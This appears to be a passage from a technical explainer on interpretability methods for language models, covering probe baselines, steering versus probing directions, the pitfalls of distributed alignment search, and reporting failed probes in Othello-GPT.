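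The New York results don't support such a claim. Names there often contain a borough or a number. The larger model's score is within the floor's margin of error, and the smaller model's is below it. In Gurnee and Tegmark's own test on boroughs left out of training, the probes did only slightly better than chance, although the two had suggested that larger models may form a map of the city.

Even the scores for the world don't show that the model stores coordinates. Suppose places are spread evenly over a square map, and the network represents only which cell of a three-by-three grid each place is in, with a separate direction for each cell. A linear probe can then predict, for every place, the coordinates of its cell's centre. Dividing an axis into n equal parts leaves 1/n² of its variance unexplained. With three parts per axis, R² is 0.89 for both coordinates, about the same as the published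 scores.

Leaving whole regions out of the probe's training data distinguishes a linear code for coordinates from a separate direction for each region. With a linear code, the probe would still work in the missing regions, but with separate directions it would never learn which coordinates go with the missing ones. Gurnee and Tegmark used held-out regions to address a similar worry. Success would still leave many possible frames, because a linear probe for latitude would work equally well if the network represented positions relative to Paris along tilted axes.

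### Reading a property and changing it

An intervention can test whether the network uses a proposed frame, as edits along the "mine" directions in the Othello network did. But a failed edit may mean only that the researcher edited along the wrong direction.

Suppose a concept raises the first of two coordinates by 1 and leaves the second unchanged. The noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 1, and the correlation between the two is 0.9. The first coordinate alone ranks an example with the concept above one without it 76% of the time. Subtracting 0.9 times the second coordinate cancels most of the noise and raises this to 95%, so the best probe uses the direction (1, −0.9). Adding that direction to the activations would also lower the second coordinate, which the concept doesn't affect. The difference between the two class averages, (1, 0), is a more natural direction for an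 edit.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this in LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B with the directions

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ,

where Δμ is the difference between the class averages, Σ is the covariance within the classes, and I is the identity matrix. A small λ corrects strongly for noise, as the best probe does in the example, and a large λ gives almost exactly Δμ. The researchers compared how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment with how well it steered the model. They adjusted the strength of each edit so that all directions had the same side effect on unrelated text.

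The best steering directions were at least as close to Δμ, the difference between averages, as the best probing directions were in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept. At the main layer studied, the steering and probing directions differed for both concepts in all three models. They were less clearly separated for a third concept, "unknown", which marks questions the model never answered correctly in six attempts. The directions come from a formula, not from trained probes. Even so, if adding a probe's direction has no effect, researchers should at least try adding Δμ before they reject the frame.

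### When an intervention can fit any hypothesis

A successful intervention shows that the network can use the edited information, but the network may also encode the property in other ways. A model may represent both a number's digits and its rough magnitude, and editing one could have little effect if later layers rely on the other. A researcher could compare the two encodings by setting them to conflicting values and checking which value appears in the output.

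A more serious problem arises when researchers train the edit itself. Distributed alignment search, a common method for causal abstraction, uses a learned map φ, usually a rotation, to convert activations into new coordinates. The researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies some of these coordinates from one run into the other, converts the result back to activations and lets the network continue. Training adjusts φ until the output matches what the hypothesis predicts for that swap.

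Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that if the map φ can be any reversible function, then under fairly mild conditions it can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task. The main condition is that different inputs always give different activations. The map can then recover the whole input, compute the answer the hypothesis predicts, and output activations that make the later layers produce that answer. In Othello, a hypothesis about "black" and "white" could pass such a test because the map itself converts colours into owners.

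In experiments, training found such maps. One task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. With nonlinear maps, the hypothesis fitted perfectly even in Pythia models with random weights, which cannot do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model. The nonlinear maps failed when the test sentences used names missing from the training data, so testing on new values is a useful safeguard here too.

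*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) responds that such questions are best studied alongside generalisation and prediction. It also notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained language model that represents a causal variable nonlinearly, although some features need several dimensions. This is a reason to start with linear maps, but they have problems too.

In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe a model that chooses between "is" and "are" by whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records the subject's gender but has no connection to anything later in the model. Say this neuron is −2 for "man" and +2 for "woman", and the value along the number direction is −1 for singular and +1 for plural. A rotation can combine the two into a coordinate halfway between them. Copying this coordinate from a sentence about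 a woman into one about a man raises both values by 2. The number value goes from −1 to +1, and the model writes "are". The test then suggests that gender controls the verb, although the model never uses gender to choose it.

The same researchers found such false features in real models performing grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. These maps link a direction that identifies the input to an unrelated direction that changes the output.

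The Othello edits are less vulnerable to this problem. Nanda and colleagues trained their probe only on the state of the board, not on the effects of edits, so training could not have selected a direction for producing the desired moves. When researchers do train an edit on its effects, they should test it on new values and in new contexts, and repeat the training with a hypothesis they know is false. If the false hypothesis does equally well, the method can't distinguish between frames.

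### What to report when a probe fails

A failed probe is useful to others only if they can tell which explanations it excludes. The last column of this table shows what a reader can fill in from Garg's study for the absolute labels in Othello.

| What to report | What a reader can check | Black and white labels in Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Frames tried | Whether other labels might succeed | Absolute and relative |
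| Position and layer | Whether the probe looked in the right place | Random moves, after the embedding and each of the 8 layers |
| Probe family and training data | Whether the probe was too weak or had too few examples | Linear and nonlinear, about 4,700 positions per square |
| Floor | Whether the score exceeds what simple inputs give | 76% for a linear model and 80% for decision trees, from disc placement |
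| Positive control | Whether the same method can succeed at all | 98.6% for a linear probe with relative labels |

A positive control is a property that the probe should find if the method works. A researcher who hasn't found the right frame can't use relative labels as the control, but could use a simpler property of the same squares, such as whether each one is empty. If a probe for emptiness also fails, the fault is probably in the data or the training, and the failure with black and white provides little evidence about the network.

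A probe can pass an easy control and still miss a fainter signal. To find the faintest signal the probe can detect, the researcher can add an artificial signal to the stored activations along a random direction and weaken it until the probe no longer detects it. The probe's failure on the tested labels then rules out a linear code for those labels above that strength, at the layers and positions the probe read.
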